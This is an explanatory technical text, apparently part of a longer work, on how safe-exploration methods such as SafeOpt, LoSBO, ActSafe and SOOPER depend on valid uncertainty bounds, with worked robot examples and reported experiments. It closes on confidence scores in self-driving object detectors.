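Suppose the walking robot's score measures its stability. The score must stay above 0 and changes by at most 2 for each metre per second of speed. The robot can safely walk at 1.0 m/s, and after a few trials its estimate of the score at that speed has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With β = 2, the lower limit is 0.6. A score of 0.6 can fall to 0 only if the speed changes by at least 0.3 m/s, so speeds from 0.7 to 1.3 m/s join the safe set. With β = 10, the lower limit is 0.2, and the safe set runs from 0.9 to 1.1 m/s.

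The robot might next try 1.3 m/s. If the lower limit there rises to 0.3, the safe set extends to 1.45 m/s. Because the safe set grows outwards in this way, SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap. If the robot falls at every speed between 1.6 and 2 m/s but runs stably above that, SafeOpt will never discover the stable run. Sui and colleagues therefore promise only that SafeOpt will find the best setting it can reach safely.

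SafeOpt was tested on recordings of 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations in rats with spinal injuries. An ordinary optimistic search soon picked a configuration below the safety threshold. SafeOpt very rarely did, and it still explored a large part of the configurations it could safely reach.

A popular variant in robotics leaves out the slope limit and allows any setting whose own lower confidence bound is above the threshold, so safety depends only on the confidence band. Sui and colleagues also mention this option.

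### A band that holds everywhere at once

The safety proof assumes that the starting settings really are safe, that the slope limit is correct and that the measurement noise is bounded. It also assumes a known limit on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness. Under these assumptions, Sui and colleagues can choose β so that

P(lower limit ≤ *f*(*x*) ≤ upper limit, for every *x* and in every round) ≥ 1 − δ,

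where δ is the accepted probability of failure. A band with this property is called valid.

Validity is much stricter than calibration because it requires the band to contain the true value at every setting. If the Gaussian process is a correct model, a band of two standard deviations on each side contains the true value at about 95% of settings, so it is well calibrated. But if the settings fall into 20 regions with independent errors, the chance that the band is right in all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a well-calibrated band will usually be wrong somewhere.

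Dangerous errors in the band are also more common among the settings the algorithm tries than among settings in general. The algorithm adds a setting to the safe set when the band's lower limit there is high, so it is more likely to add settings where that limit is too high.

Another difference is what the probability refers to. The Gaussian process's 95% is an average over all the functions its prior allows, but the guarantee has to hold for a particular robot's one fixed function, with only the measurement noise being random.

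In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) tested how often a function leaves a confidence band of two standard deviations. They generated 100 random functions and, for each, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. They counted the band as failing if the function left it anywhere. The band failed for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. That is nearly the largest spread possible with this average, so the band must have almost always held for many functions and almost always failed for others. The measurements came from only a quarter of the input range, and many failures were probably in the rest of it. Those failures still matter because SafeOpt also has to judge settings where it has no data.

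### Why nobody knows how wide the band should be

The norm, in full the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, is a single number that is larger for functions that reach extreme values or change quickly, relative to what is typical under the kernel (the Gaussian process's smoothness assumption). Suppose two settings are close enough for the kernel to give them a correlation of 0.9. A function that equals 1 at both has a norm of at least 1.03, while one that equals 1 at the first and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 4.47, because it changes so much over a short distance. If the settings were far enough apart to be uncorrelated, the same change would require a norm of only 1.41.

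The norm matters because it limits how far the function can be from the estimate. Before any data, a Gaussian process with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 gives the band 0 ± β. A function with norm *B* can reach a height of *B*, so the band is too narrow unless β is at least *B*. Modern formulas set

β = *B* + a term for the measurement noise,

and a program can calculate the noise term from the data and a known limit on the noise. The user has to supply *B*.

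Another problem with the original paper's formula is its very large constants. The formula includes a quantity γ for how much the trials can reveal about the function. Even with γ as low as 1 and an accepted failure probability of 1%, it puts the limits more than 300 standard deviations from the mean on the tenth trial, so hardly any setting would qualify as safe. Later formulas give much narrower bands, but they still require *B*.

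Measurements alone are not enough to determine *B*. The values of 1.03, 4.47 and 1.41 above are minimums, because the function could have a narrow dip between the two settings that would make its norm much larger. More generally, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) state in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that, without further assumptions, a finite set of measurements gives only an underestimate of the norm.

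Engineering knowledge does not supply a numerical limit on the norm either. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one that treats it as a kind of energy with a heavy penalty on rapid oscillation. These descriptions give a good intuition for what makes a norm large, but the group knew of no realistic case in which anyone had used them to turn practical knowledge about a machine into a numerical limit. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) repeats this conclusion for control engineers.

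A user could guess a high number to be careful, but the band may then be so wide that no new setting qualifies as safe and the search cannot start. The user may also struggle to tell whether 10 or 1,000 is a high guess for a given robot. Adjusting β by trial and error would mean risking the harm the method is supposed to prevent, because the trials that reveal a bad β are the unsafe ones.

So programmers usually fix β at 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a theoretically justified band. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) reports that the practice has continued and describes the resulting guarantees as "mundane in practice". Theoretical work often still assumes that the limit is known, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does for a robot's unknown dynamics.

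### How often wrong bands lead to unsafe trials

Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of exactly 10. They set the safety threshold slightly below each function's average, so part of the range was unsafe. They ran every version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with fresh noise each time and 20 trials per run. All versions had the right kernel and a correct slope limit. One used β = 2, and the others calculated β from an assumed norm with δ = 0.01, which should keep unsafe runs below 1%.

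| Version of SafeOpt | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never start exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is the score of the setting the algorithm rates best at the end, on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

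With an assumed norm of 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs is below the promised 1%, so a test based only on averages would pass it. But on the worst function, the rate is 13 times what the guarantee allows. That function accounts for 1,338 of the 8,590 unsafe runs, or about 16%. An engineer tuning a single robot has only one function and cannot tell in advance whether it is one of the bad ones.

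Using the correct norm removed the violations. Fiedler and colleagues carried out a million runs and none was unsafe, although the guarantee would have allowed up to 10,000 unsafe runs. The band was therefore valid, but it was much wider than these functions required, so nearly a third of the runs never tried anything new. Doubling the assumed norm more than doubled that share.

Two thirds of the runs with an assumed norm of 20 never started, but final performance falls less than this would suggest, probably because Fiedler and colleagues drew each starting point from the safe stretch around the function's maximum. A run that stayed where it began could therefore still score fairly well. This choice also ruled out an unsafe gap between the starting point and the best setting, which a real machine might have.

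The test was also easier than a real application because the functions were smooth and had only one input, and the algorithms were given their steepness. Real users also have to choose the kernel, including its length scale, which sets how quickly the correlation between settings falls with distance. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, some runs were unsafe even though the assumed norm was still 10.

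Despite these results, researchers have used SafeOpt with a fixed β successfully on real machines, including quadrotor drones. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that a fixed β makes a search "cautious" in practice but does not guarantee safety, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) takes a similar view. Whether caution is enough depends on how serious a failure would be. An engineer might accept one unsafe run in 25 in exchange for faster learning if a fall only ends the trial, but that rate would be far too high in a medical application.

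### Optimism and pessimism with the same wrong band

SafeOpt uses the lower limit of the confidence band to determine what it may try, which makes it pessimistic. The optimistic agents in the previous section used the upper limit, so the same error in the band has different consequences for them.

| | Band too narrow (overconfident) | Band too wide (underconfident) |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimism** (choose by the upper limit) | The agent abandons a good action after a few unlucky trials. | The agent keeps returning to poor actions and wastes trials. |
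| **Pessimism** (permit by the lower limit) | The agent tries unsafe settings. | The agent refuses safe settings, and may never start exploring. |

The rules also differ in which error is likely to last. It is overconfidence under optimism and underconfidence under pessimism. An underconfident agent following the pessimistic rule never tries the settings it wrongly considers dangerous, so it never learns that they are safe. An overconfident agent following that rule does get the data that would correct it, but only by making the unsafe trial.

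SafeOpt uses the lower confidence limit to decide which settings join the safe set, and the upper limit to help decide which of those are worth trying. Both limits depend on the same β. A β large enough for safety slows exploration, and reducing it to explore faster can admit unsafe settings.

### Safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues resolved this conflict by no longer using the band for safety. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), keeps the slope limit that SafeOpt already needs, known as the Lipschitz constant. It adds a noise limit *E*, the largest error that a measurement can have, and no longer needs the norm.

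After measuring a value *y* at setting *x*, LoSBO admits a new setting *x*′ at distance *d* if

*y* − *E* − *Ld* ≥ *h*.

The safety proof is short.

- The measurement is wrong by at most *E*, so *f*(*x*) ≥ *y* − *E*.
- The score falls by at most *Ld* between the two settings, so *f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*) − *Ld*.
- Together these give *f*(*x*′) ≥ *y* − *E* − *Ld* ≥ *h*, so the new setting is safe.

The starting settings are safe by assumption and every later addition is safe by this argument, so the algorithm never makes an unsafe trial. Unlike SafeOpt's guarantee, this one holds with certainty and doesn't depend on β, the kernel or the Gaussian process. A user can therefore adjust β freely to improve exploration, even during a search.

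On the 100 functions in the table above, LoSBO with β = 2 had no unsafe runs, and only 0.018% of its runs failed to start. Its final performance was 90.90%, better than any version of SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that it performed so well because a band with β = 2 is overconfident for functions with a norm of 10. This overconfidence made LoSBO explore more aggressively within the safe set, but could not add unsafe settings to that set.

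LoSBO's guarantee holds only if both of its limits are correct. Suppose the walking robot measures a stability of 0.7 at 1.0 m/s, with *E* = 0.1 and *L* = 2. LoSBO then permits speeds up to 1.3 m/s. If the true slope can be as steep as 4, stability at 1.3 m/s could be as low as −0.6, which would make the robot fall. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope limit from the true function and added 10%, so the results do not show how LoSBO performs when that limit is wrong.

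When a setting is safe but close to the threshold, noise can push its measurement below the threshold, which might trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues therefore used twice the true noise limit in their tests, which makes such false alarms less likely but also makes the safe set grow more slowly.

LoSBO also has no guarantee that it will find the best reachable setting. SafeOpt's proof that it does so depends on using the same band for safety and exploration, so the proof does not carry over to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they found none in their experiments. Like SafeOpt, LoSBO has to check a grid of settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three inputs. Fiedler and colleagues therefore built a version without a grid and ran it on test functions with up to ten inputs.

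The main argument for LoSBO is that engineers can understand and check its assumptions. A slope limit bounds how much performance can change when a setting changes by a given amount. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physics or from a detailed simulation. Estimating it on the machine would be circular, because the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that the slope and noise limits are usually unknown too, and that a slope limit is about as hard to estimate as the norm. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* also says that finding a slope limit is not trivial. Tokmak and colleagues show how steep a real function can be with an example in which an engineer tunes a number *a* that multiplies a system's distance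 from its target at every step. After 100,000 steps, a starting distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 if *a* = 0.9999, but grows to about 22,000 if *a* = 1.0001.

Many controllers become unstable beyond some point, and performance can collapse there. This can explain why norms tend to be large near unsafe regions, but it is just as much of a problem for a slope limit. A slope limit that covers the collapse may be so high that almost no new setting qualifies as safe anywhere else.

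### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and try to estimate it during the search. The measurements alone give only an underestimate, so their method also needs an assumption about what the function could look like elsewhere. The first version, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, allowing for noise, and calculates the norm of each. It then requires the assumed norm to be at least the average of these norms plus a safety margin.

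The estimate tightens as data accumulate. In an example with a true norm of 1, the method required an assumed norm of at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. Its guarantee assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least the true norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that a very rough function can break this assumption, especially when there are few measurements. They also did not prove that the whole search is safe, leaving that to later work.

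The 2025 version supplies that proof and makes the estimate tighter. The program takes the norms of 1,000 random functions, discards some of the largest, and uses the largest that remains instead of the average. With the researchers' settings, it can discard nearly 80. A neural network also predicts the norm, and the program uses the prediction if it is higher. In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm twice.

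The version also uses separate norms for small regions around the settings it has tried. A function may be smooth near the starting point and very rough far away, as in the unstable system example. A single norm for the whole range has to cover the rough part, which makes the band too wide everywhere. With local norms, the algorithm can explore faster where the function is smooth and use a finer grid within each region.

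Tokmak and colleagues compared the new version with SafeOpt on a function with a true norm of 5. SafeOpt ran unsafe trials with an assumed norm of 1, and did not find the maximum in the available trials with an assumed norm of 25. The new version found the maximum without an unsafe trial.

They then tested the algorithms on six simulated control tasks with one to eight adjustable settings. For each task, they trained a controller, changed the simulation and let the algorithms adjust the controller to the new conditions. For example, a controller for landing a spacecraft had to cope with a 3 m/s wind. The new method improved performance in all six tasks with no unsafe trials. SafeOpt often made unsafe trials, such as crashing the lander, when its assumed norm was small, and mostly explored little or stopped early when the norm was large. On a real pendulum, all 30 of the new method's trials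 were safe.

The proven guarantee is weaker than these results. With the researchers' settings, it gives 99% confidence that the norm estimate is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. The rest of the band holds with a probability of 99%, so the probability that every trial is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. The corresponding figure in Fiedler and colleagues' experiments was 99%, but that assumed a known norm.

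Some newer methods state their safety guarantees for each trial rather than for the whole search, as *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) does in its safety theorem. These guarantees are easy to misread, because even if each trial is safe with 99% probability, the chance of at least one unsafe trial in a search of 20 could be as high as 20%.

A more basic problem with the 2025 method is that its proof assumes the norms of the true function and the random functions come from the same probability distribution. Nobody knows the distribution of real functions, so the program has to use an invented one, and Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this brings in a prior belief about the function. Instead of guessing the norm, the user guesses what kinds of function are likely. The test on 200 functions can't show how good that guess is for real machines,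 because Tokmak and colleagues built the test functions in much the same way as the random ones.

In 2026, researchers from both groups worked together on the problem. Wenzel and colleagues write that they know of no earlier method for estimating the norm that was both reliable and theoretically well founded. Their method measures the function on finer and finer grids and, at each stage, calculates the smallest norm that fits the data. This value rises towards the true norm as the grid becomes finer. For functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory predicts the shape of this rise, so the method can fit a curve to the values and estimate their limit.

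This method works when someone can measure the function anywhere, safely and without noise. For example, an engineer who wants a fast approximation of a slow control program can run the slow program on a computer as often as necessary. The method does not suit a robot learning to walk, because the robot has noisy sensors and cannot measure its stability at speeds that might make it fall. It also does not cover the Gaussian kernel, one of the most widely used kernels.

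Every method therefore needs some assumption that its data cannot confirm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that without prior knowledge, no policy can be certified as safe. Where physics or a good simulation gives a credible slope limit, LoSBO's assumptions are the easiest to check. Where neither does, estimating the norm is probably better than fixing β at 2, because the estimate at least changes with the data. The guarantee still depends on a guess about which functions are likely.

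## Can agents built on neural networks know which actions are safe to try?

SafeOpt and its variants search over a few settings, such as a robot's walking speed. A neural network that controls every joint has thousands of adjustable numbers, far too many to check on a grid. Researchers therefore apply the uncertainty estimate to a dynamics model, a learned function that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. An agent with such a model can simulate a plan before trying it and reject the plan if any outcome within the model's error limits is unsafe.

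### What the proofs assume

The safety proofs for these agents assume that the error limits are correct. Yarden As, Bhavya Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, write the assumption as

|*f*(*s*, *a*) − μ(*s*, *a*)| ≤ βσ(*s*, *a*), for every state *s* and action *a*, in every episode,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here *f* gives the true next state, μ is the model's prediction, σ is its epistemic uncertainty and β sets the width of the limits. Papers in this field call such a model "well-calibrated", but the condition is validity, which is much stricter than calibration.

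A Gaussian process can meet the condition if the user knows a limit on the norm of *f*, but engineers have no good way to find that limit. For neural networks, the ActSafe paper suggests the recalibration method of Kuleshov and colleagues, and *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* suggests it for predictions one step ahead. But recalibration corrects coverage only on average, and only for states like those the agent has already visited.

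Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, are open about this gap. They call obtaining a well-calibrated model "a challenging open question", especially under distribution shift. Their own method trains a barrier certificate, a function *h* of the state with three properties:

- *h* is at least 0 in the state where the agent starts.
- *h* is negative in every unsafe state.
- If *h* is at least 0 in the current state, it is also at least 0 in every next state that the model considers possible.

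Together these mean that an agent following the certified policy never reaches an unsafe state. The certificate also excludes states that are safe now but inevitably lead to failure, such as a car heading towards a wall too fast to stop in time.

The proof holds only if the model's set of possible next states includes the true one. In the experiments, Luo and Ma trained several networks and used the networks' predictions as the complete set. The true state will almost never exactly match one of these few predictions, so the condition does not strictly hold. Luo and Ma describe the set as a coarse approximation and do not claim a formal guarantee for the whole system.

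The method still worked on four simulated tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart. It had no safety violations in four runs of each task, while earlier algorithms needed at least 80 unsafe attempts even on a simple pendulum. But the state in these tasks consisted of only two to four numbers. When the state had more numbers, Luo and Ma found it harder to learn a model that was accurate and calibrated, even on data similar to its training data.

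Since then, researchers have proved stronger results and moved on to camera images and real machines, but the assumption still appears in the proofs published in 2026.

### How planning finds the model's mistakes

An agent uses its model to search for the plan with the best predicted outcome, but a plan may rank first because the model overestimates its outcome. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) calls this model exploitation, where the agent finds behaviour that earns a high reward in the model but a lower one in the real environment.

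Suppose the walking robot's model predicts the speed of 100 gaits. Ninety are similar to gaits the robot has tried, and the other ten are unfamiliar.

| | Number | True speed | Standard deviation of the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar gaits | 90 | 1.0 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| Unfamiliar gaits | 10 | 0.8 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

The errors average zero in both groups, so the prediction for a randomly chosen gait is right on average. But the robot chooses the gait with the highest prediction. The highest prediction is typically about 1.05 m/s among the familiar gaits and 1.11 m/s among the unfamiliar ones, so the robot picks an unfamiliar gait about two times in three and walks more slowly than it could have. Searching more gaits makes this worse, and with 1,000 gaits in the same proportions, the robot almost always picks an unfamiliar one.

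A good uncertainty estimate largely solves the problem. If the robot subtracts two standard deviations from each prediction before comparing them, it picks an unfamiliar gait only about 1% of the time. But if the model is overconfident and gives a standard deviation of 0.02 for every gait, the subtraction lowers every prediction by the same amount, so the robot's choice doesn't change.

The same happens with predictions of danger. An agent searching for fast gaits with a low predicted risk of falling will tend to find gaits whose risk the model underestimates. A model whose errors are small on average can therefore still be unsafe to plan with.

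### Stopping the simulation in time

One common remedy is to simulate only a few steps ahead, so that errors have little time to build up, but the agent can then miss later consequences. Frauenknecht and colleagues instead let the simulation run longer and stop it when the model becomes unreliable.

They use an ensemble of networks. The simulation stops if the networks' disagreement about a single step exceeds a threshold, which suggests that the robot has entered unfamiliar territory. It also stops if small uncertainties add up to too much over many steps.

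The second limit relies on a method called Infoprop, which combines the networks' predictions into one estimate and separately calculates how much information about the real robot each step loses. The simulation ends when the total loss is too high. An ordinary simulation instead picks one network at random for each step, so the networks' disagreement looks like randomness in the robot's movements. Over many steps, the simulated robot behaves much more erratically than the real one.

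Both limits depend on the networks' predictions differing where they are wrong. If all the networks make the same mistake, the simulation continues. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the networks are flexible enough to represent the real dynamics and that their errors average out within the trusted region.

A designer could, however, choose a useful stopping threshold even for the ensemble that Singh examined, which ranked its errors well but greatly understated their size. A safety proof would also need accurate estimates of that size.

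The approach has worked on a physical robot, the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle that falls over unless its motors react quickly. The robot collected data by driving, and a computing cluster used the data to improve the model and train the controller. After 11 minutes of driving, the robot raced substantially better than with a conventional controller that plans using equations of its motion. The model was therefore good enough to learn from quickly, but the comparison did not measure safety during learning.

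To make exploration safer, the same group developed Dyna-SAuR, which trains a second network to filter the controller's actions. When the controller proposes an action that could lead to a failure or into an uncertain region, the filter replaces it with the closest action that it classifies as safe. As the model improves, the filter permits more actions. Frauenknecht and colleagues report about a hundredth as many failures as with methods that only limit failures on average, but they say that the filter has no rigorous safety guarantee. The only hardware demonstration in their overview uses the Wheelbot.

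### ActSafe

ActSafe combines optimism about what the agent can learn with pessimism about safety. It defines safety as a limit *d* on the expected total cost of an episode. For example, if a collision costs 1 and *d* is 0.1, the agent may average one collision every ten episodes. Frauenknecht and colleagues object that a limit on the average is not enough for many applications.

The algorithm keeps a set of plausible models, which are all those within the error limits. It has two stages.

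1. **Expansion.** The agent considers only policies whose expected cost is at most *d* under every plausible model. Among these, it picks the policy that could take it through the most uncertain states. The new data rule out some of the plausible models, which can make more policies permissible.
2. **Exploitation.** After a fixed number of episodes, the agent looks for the permitted policy with the highest reward.

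Suppose five plausible models predict that a fast gait will cause an average of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15 falls per episode, respectively. If the limit is 0.1, the agent rejects the gait because the last model's prediction exceeds it. The agent then tries slower gaits, and if the results rule out that model, the fast gait becomes permissible. The method fails if the true average is 0.3, far above all five predictions.

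The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. It also gives a number of episodes after which the agent's policy is close to the best one it can reach safely. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies this number by at least 64. The theorem assumes the limit on the norm and a known safe policy to start from.

In the experiments closest to the theory, As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and a simulated pole on a cart. ActSafe had no safety violations in ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average prediction and ignored uncertainty was unsafe, which is good evidence that pessimism prevented the violations. The pessimism also lowered ActSafe's final reward.

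Gaussian processes are hard to use with camera images, so for those tasks the researchers used an ensemble of neural networks instead. The set of plausible models then contained only the members of the ensemble. The researchers also considered it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network, so they let each agent collect data for 200,000 steps before requiring it to behave safely. They compare this initial period, which made up less than 5% of the data, to a supervised test phase.

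After this phase, ActSafe violated the safety limits much less than the other methods on the simulated navigation tasks, but did not eliminate violations. In a harder set of tasks, where the agent received a reward only for reaching its goal, it exceeded the limit once. The zero-violation results therefore come from simple simulations with Gaussian processes. With neural networks, violations fell after an unsafe start.

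### SOOPER

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which avoids the unsafe start by giving the agent a cautious policy that already works. This policy may come from a simulator or earlier data. The agent explores with its own policy and switches to the cautious one when the risk becomes too high.

Before each action, the program adds up the cost so far in the episode, the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty along the way. If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

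Suppose the limit is 1, the cost so far is 0.3 and the predicted further cost is 0.4. With an uncertainty penalty of 0.2, the total is 0.9, so the agent continues. In a less familiar place the penalty might be 0.5, which raises the total to 1.2, so the agent switches to the cautious policy. If the model is overconfident, the penalty is too small and the agent may switch too late to prevent a collision. If it is underconfident, the agent switches so early that it hardly improves on the cautious policy.

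The agent trains its own policy inside the model. A simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from that point. The agent so learns to avoid triggering the switch when it can earn more reward itself. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes it explore while it learns the task. ActSafe has a separate exploration stage in which rewards can be arbitrarily low, whereas SOOPER also has a proven limit on the total reward lost during learning.

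The proof that SOOPER stays within the cost limit also requires a well-calibrated model, as well as known limits on the norm and slopes. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues used the spread of an ensemble's predictions as the uncertainty. They say this was reliable in practice on their tasks, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

SOOPER stayed within the safety limits on five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from a simulation with slightly different dynamics. It also did so when learning from camera images of a simulated pole on a cart. The researchers then tested it on a real remote-controlled race car, which chose an action 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car stayed within the safety limit throughout and eventually earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

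The race car experiment is the best evidence here that an ensemble can support safe learning on a real machine. It does not show that the ensemble's error limits were valid, because the cautious policy may have compensated for some that were wrong. Five runs are also too few to measure how often learning would fail.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from the same university, narrows the gap between proof and practice. No algorithm can check every plausible model, so this one checks a finite sample of them, and it has a proof of safety. The researchers tested it in simulation and on robot hardware. The proof still relies on assumptions about the dynamics, and the version for complex tasks again uses an ensemble.

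### When caution stops the agent from learning

Wider error limits would make these agents safer, but they can also prevent exploration. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies how far an agent can explore if it must never leave the region it knows to be safe. A larger safe region provides more data, which makes the model more accurate, and a more accurate model allows a larger safe region. The process ends when neither can improve any further.

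They prove that the region can grow only if data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside it. This requires an assumption that connects the inside to the outside, such as a slope limit on the dynamics. In one simulation, an agent controlled the acceleration of a moving object and had to keep its position and speed within bounds. The true slope limit was 1.73.

| Assumed slope limit | Share of the largest possible safe region that the agent explored |
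|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

Raising the assumed limit from 1.90 to 2.00 almost completely stopped exploration. Below some level of certainty, the first data rule out too few possibilities to extend the region, so the agent never gets the data it needs to extend it further. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high limit and lowering it until exploration works, but never below the true value, which is difficult when the true value is unknown. The simulation had no neural network and only a small grid of states, so the exact threshold will not carry over to other systems.

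Agents built on neural networks can also be too cautious because of how they learn to predict danger. Many use a safety critic, a network that predicts how much harm an action will lead to. An ordinary safety critic may underestimate this harm, so researchers developed conservative critics that deliberately raise the predictions. But if the predicted harm is high everywhere, the agent can't tell which direction leads away from danger, and it may stop improving.

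*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Uncertain Safety Critic, which raises its cost predictions mainly where it is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by how strongly a small change to an example would affect the network's weights. The training penalty grows with this uncertainty and doubles where the predicted cost is above average. The method then moves the predictions for the most uncertain examples towards the costs of similar, better-known examples, so that the agent does not avoid the uncertain ones forever.

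The researchers tested the method on six simulated tasks, including driving to a goal between hazards, moving a robot arm and running at a safe speed. They compared it with six other algorithms, among them DDPG, a standard learning algorithm with no safety mechanism. The paper's abstract reports about 40% fewer safety violations. The short conference version, also titled *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026), shows that this figure is relative to DDPG on one task, where a car must press the right button. The average cost, which measures safety violations, fell from 9.5 to 6.0 on that task. The conservative critic, an existing method, had a cost of 5.6, so the new method was not safer there, although it earned more reward.

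The other main result is an 83% reduction in the error of the cost gradient, which is how predicted danger changes with the agent's actions. On one of the driving tasks, this error was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for a conservative one and 0.10 for the new one. This supports the explanation that raising predictions everywhere makes it harder to tell which changes in action increase danger.

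The clearest evidence about excess caution comes from ten test runs after training on a harder version of the button task, with a cost limit of 5.

| Method | Runs that completed the task | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 100% | 31.3 |
| Automatically adjusted penalty on cost | 0% | 0 |
| Ordinary safety critic | 0% | 0 |
| Conservative safety critic | 80% | 14.1 |
| Uncertain Safety Critic | 100% | 13.6 |

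Two methods had no safety costs but never completed the task. The Uncertain Safety Critic balanced safety and usefulness better because it always completed the task, but its average cost was nearly three times the safety limit.

Bethell and colleagues also describe the critic's uncertainty as well-calibrated because its errors were larger when its uncertainty was higher, but that shows only that the uncertainty is good for ranking predictions by their likely error.

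### When a new danger looks familiar

All these methods depend on uncertainty rising when the agent meets something new. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) shows when this works and when it does not, in an early experiment with a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting a moving pedestrian. Five networks predicted the chance of a collision for each of 11 possible movements, and each network ran 20 times with dropout, giving 100 predictions per movement. The vehicle then chose the movement with the lowest combined penalty for predicted collisions, disagreement between the predictions, and time to the goal.

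The researchers made the penalty for disagreement negative early in training, so that the vehicle preferred uncertain movements and explored, and positive later, so that it avoided them. In a test with an obstacle close to the starting point, a vehicle with a constant penalty never learned to steer around the obstacle reliably, because its caution from the beginning kept it from finding a safe route. It collided in 80% of its runs.

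After training, the researchers disturbed the vehicle's observations of the pedestrian in four ways that it had not met before.

| Observations | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with a vehicle that ignored uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | similar |
| Added noise | 0.820 | fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | fewer |
| One in five observations missing | 1.93 | similar |
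| Position hidden | 2.41 | fewer |

Uncertainty rose in all four cases and led to fewer collisions in three of them. Lütjens and colleagues then tested a more realistic kind of novelty. The vehicle had trained with pedestrians who moved out of its way and then met pedestrians who did not. This time uncertainty did not rise significantly.

The researchers suggest that dropout may have been overconfident, or that the new pedestrians did not look new to the networks. Cooperative pedestrians also walk in a straight line while the vehicle is far away, so the new pedestrians can look the same as cooperative ones until the vehicle is close. Until then, nothing prompts the vehicle to leave extra room for a pedestrian who will not step aside.

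## Why can a driving system's confidence scores hide its mistakes?

The vehicle that Lütjens and colleagues tested chose its movements directly from predicted collision risks. In many self-driving cars, an uncertainty estimate passes through several programs before it can affect the brakes, and any of them may simplify the estimate or delete the object it belongs to. The planner can then receive a list of high-scoring objects with no sign that a pedestrian is missing.

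### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a person in a dark coat starts to cross an unlit road ahead of the car. The detector draws many candidate boxes on each camera image and gives each box a probability for every class, including "background" for no object. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, starts with 1,000 boxes per image. Its software then deletes boxes that score below a cut-off and any that seem to be duplicates, as *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2022) describes. If the box around the person scores 0.2 for pedestrian and the cut-off is 0.3, the software deletes it, and the planner gets the same list as it would for an empty road.

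A few images later the person is closer, and the box scores 0.45 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist and 0.2 for background. This time the software keeps the box. But if it passes on only the most likely class, the planner receives no sign that the person could be a cyclist, who would move faster. Huseljic and colleagues therefore want all the class probabilities to be calibrated, not only the highest.

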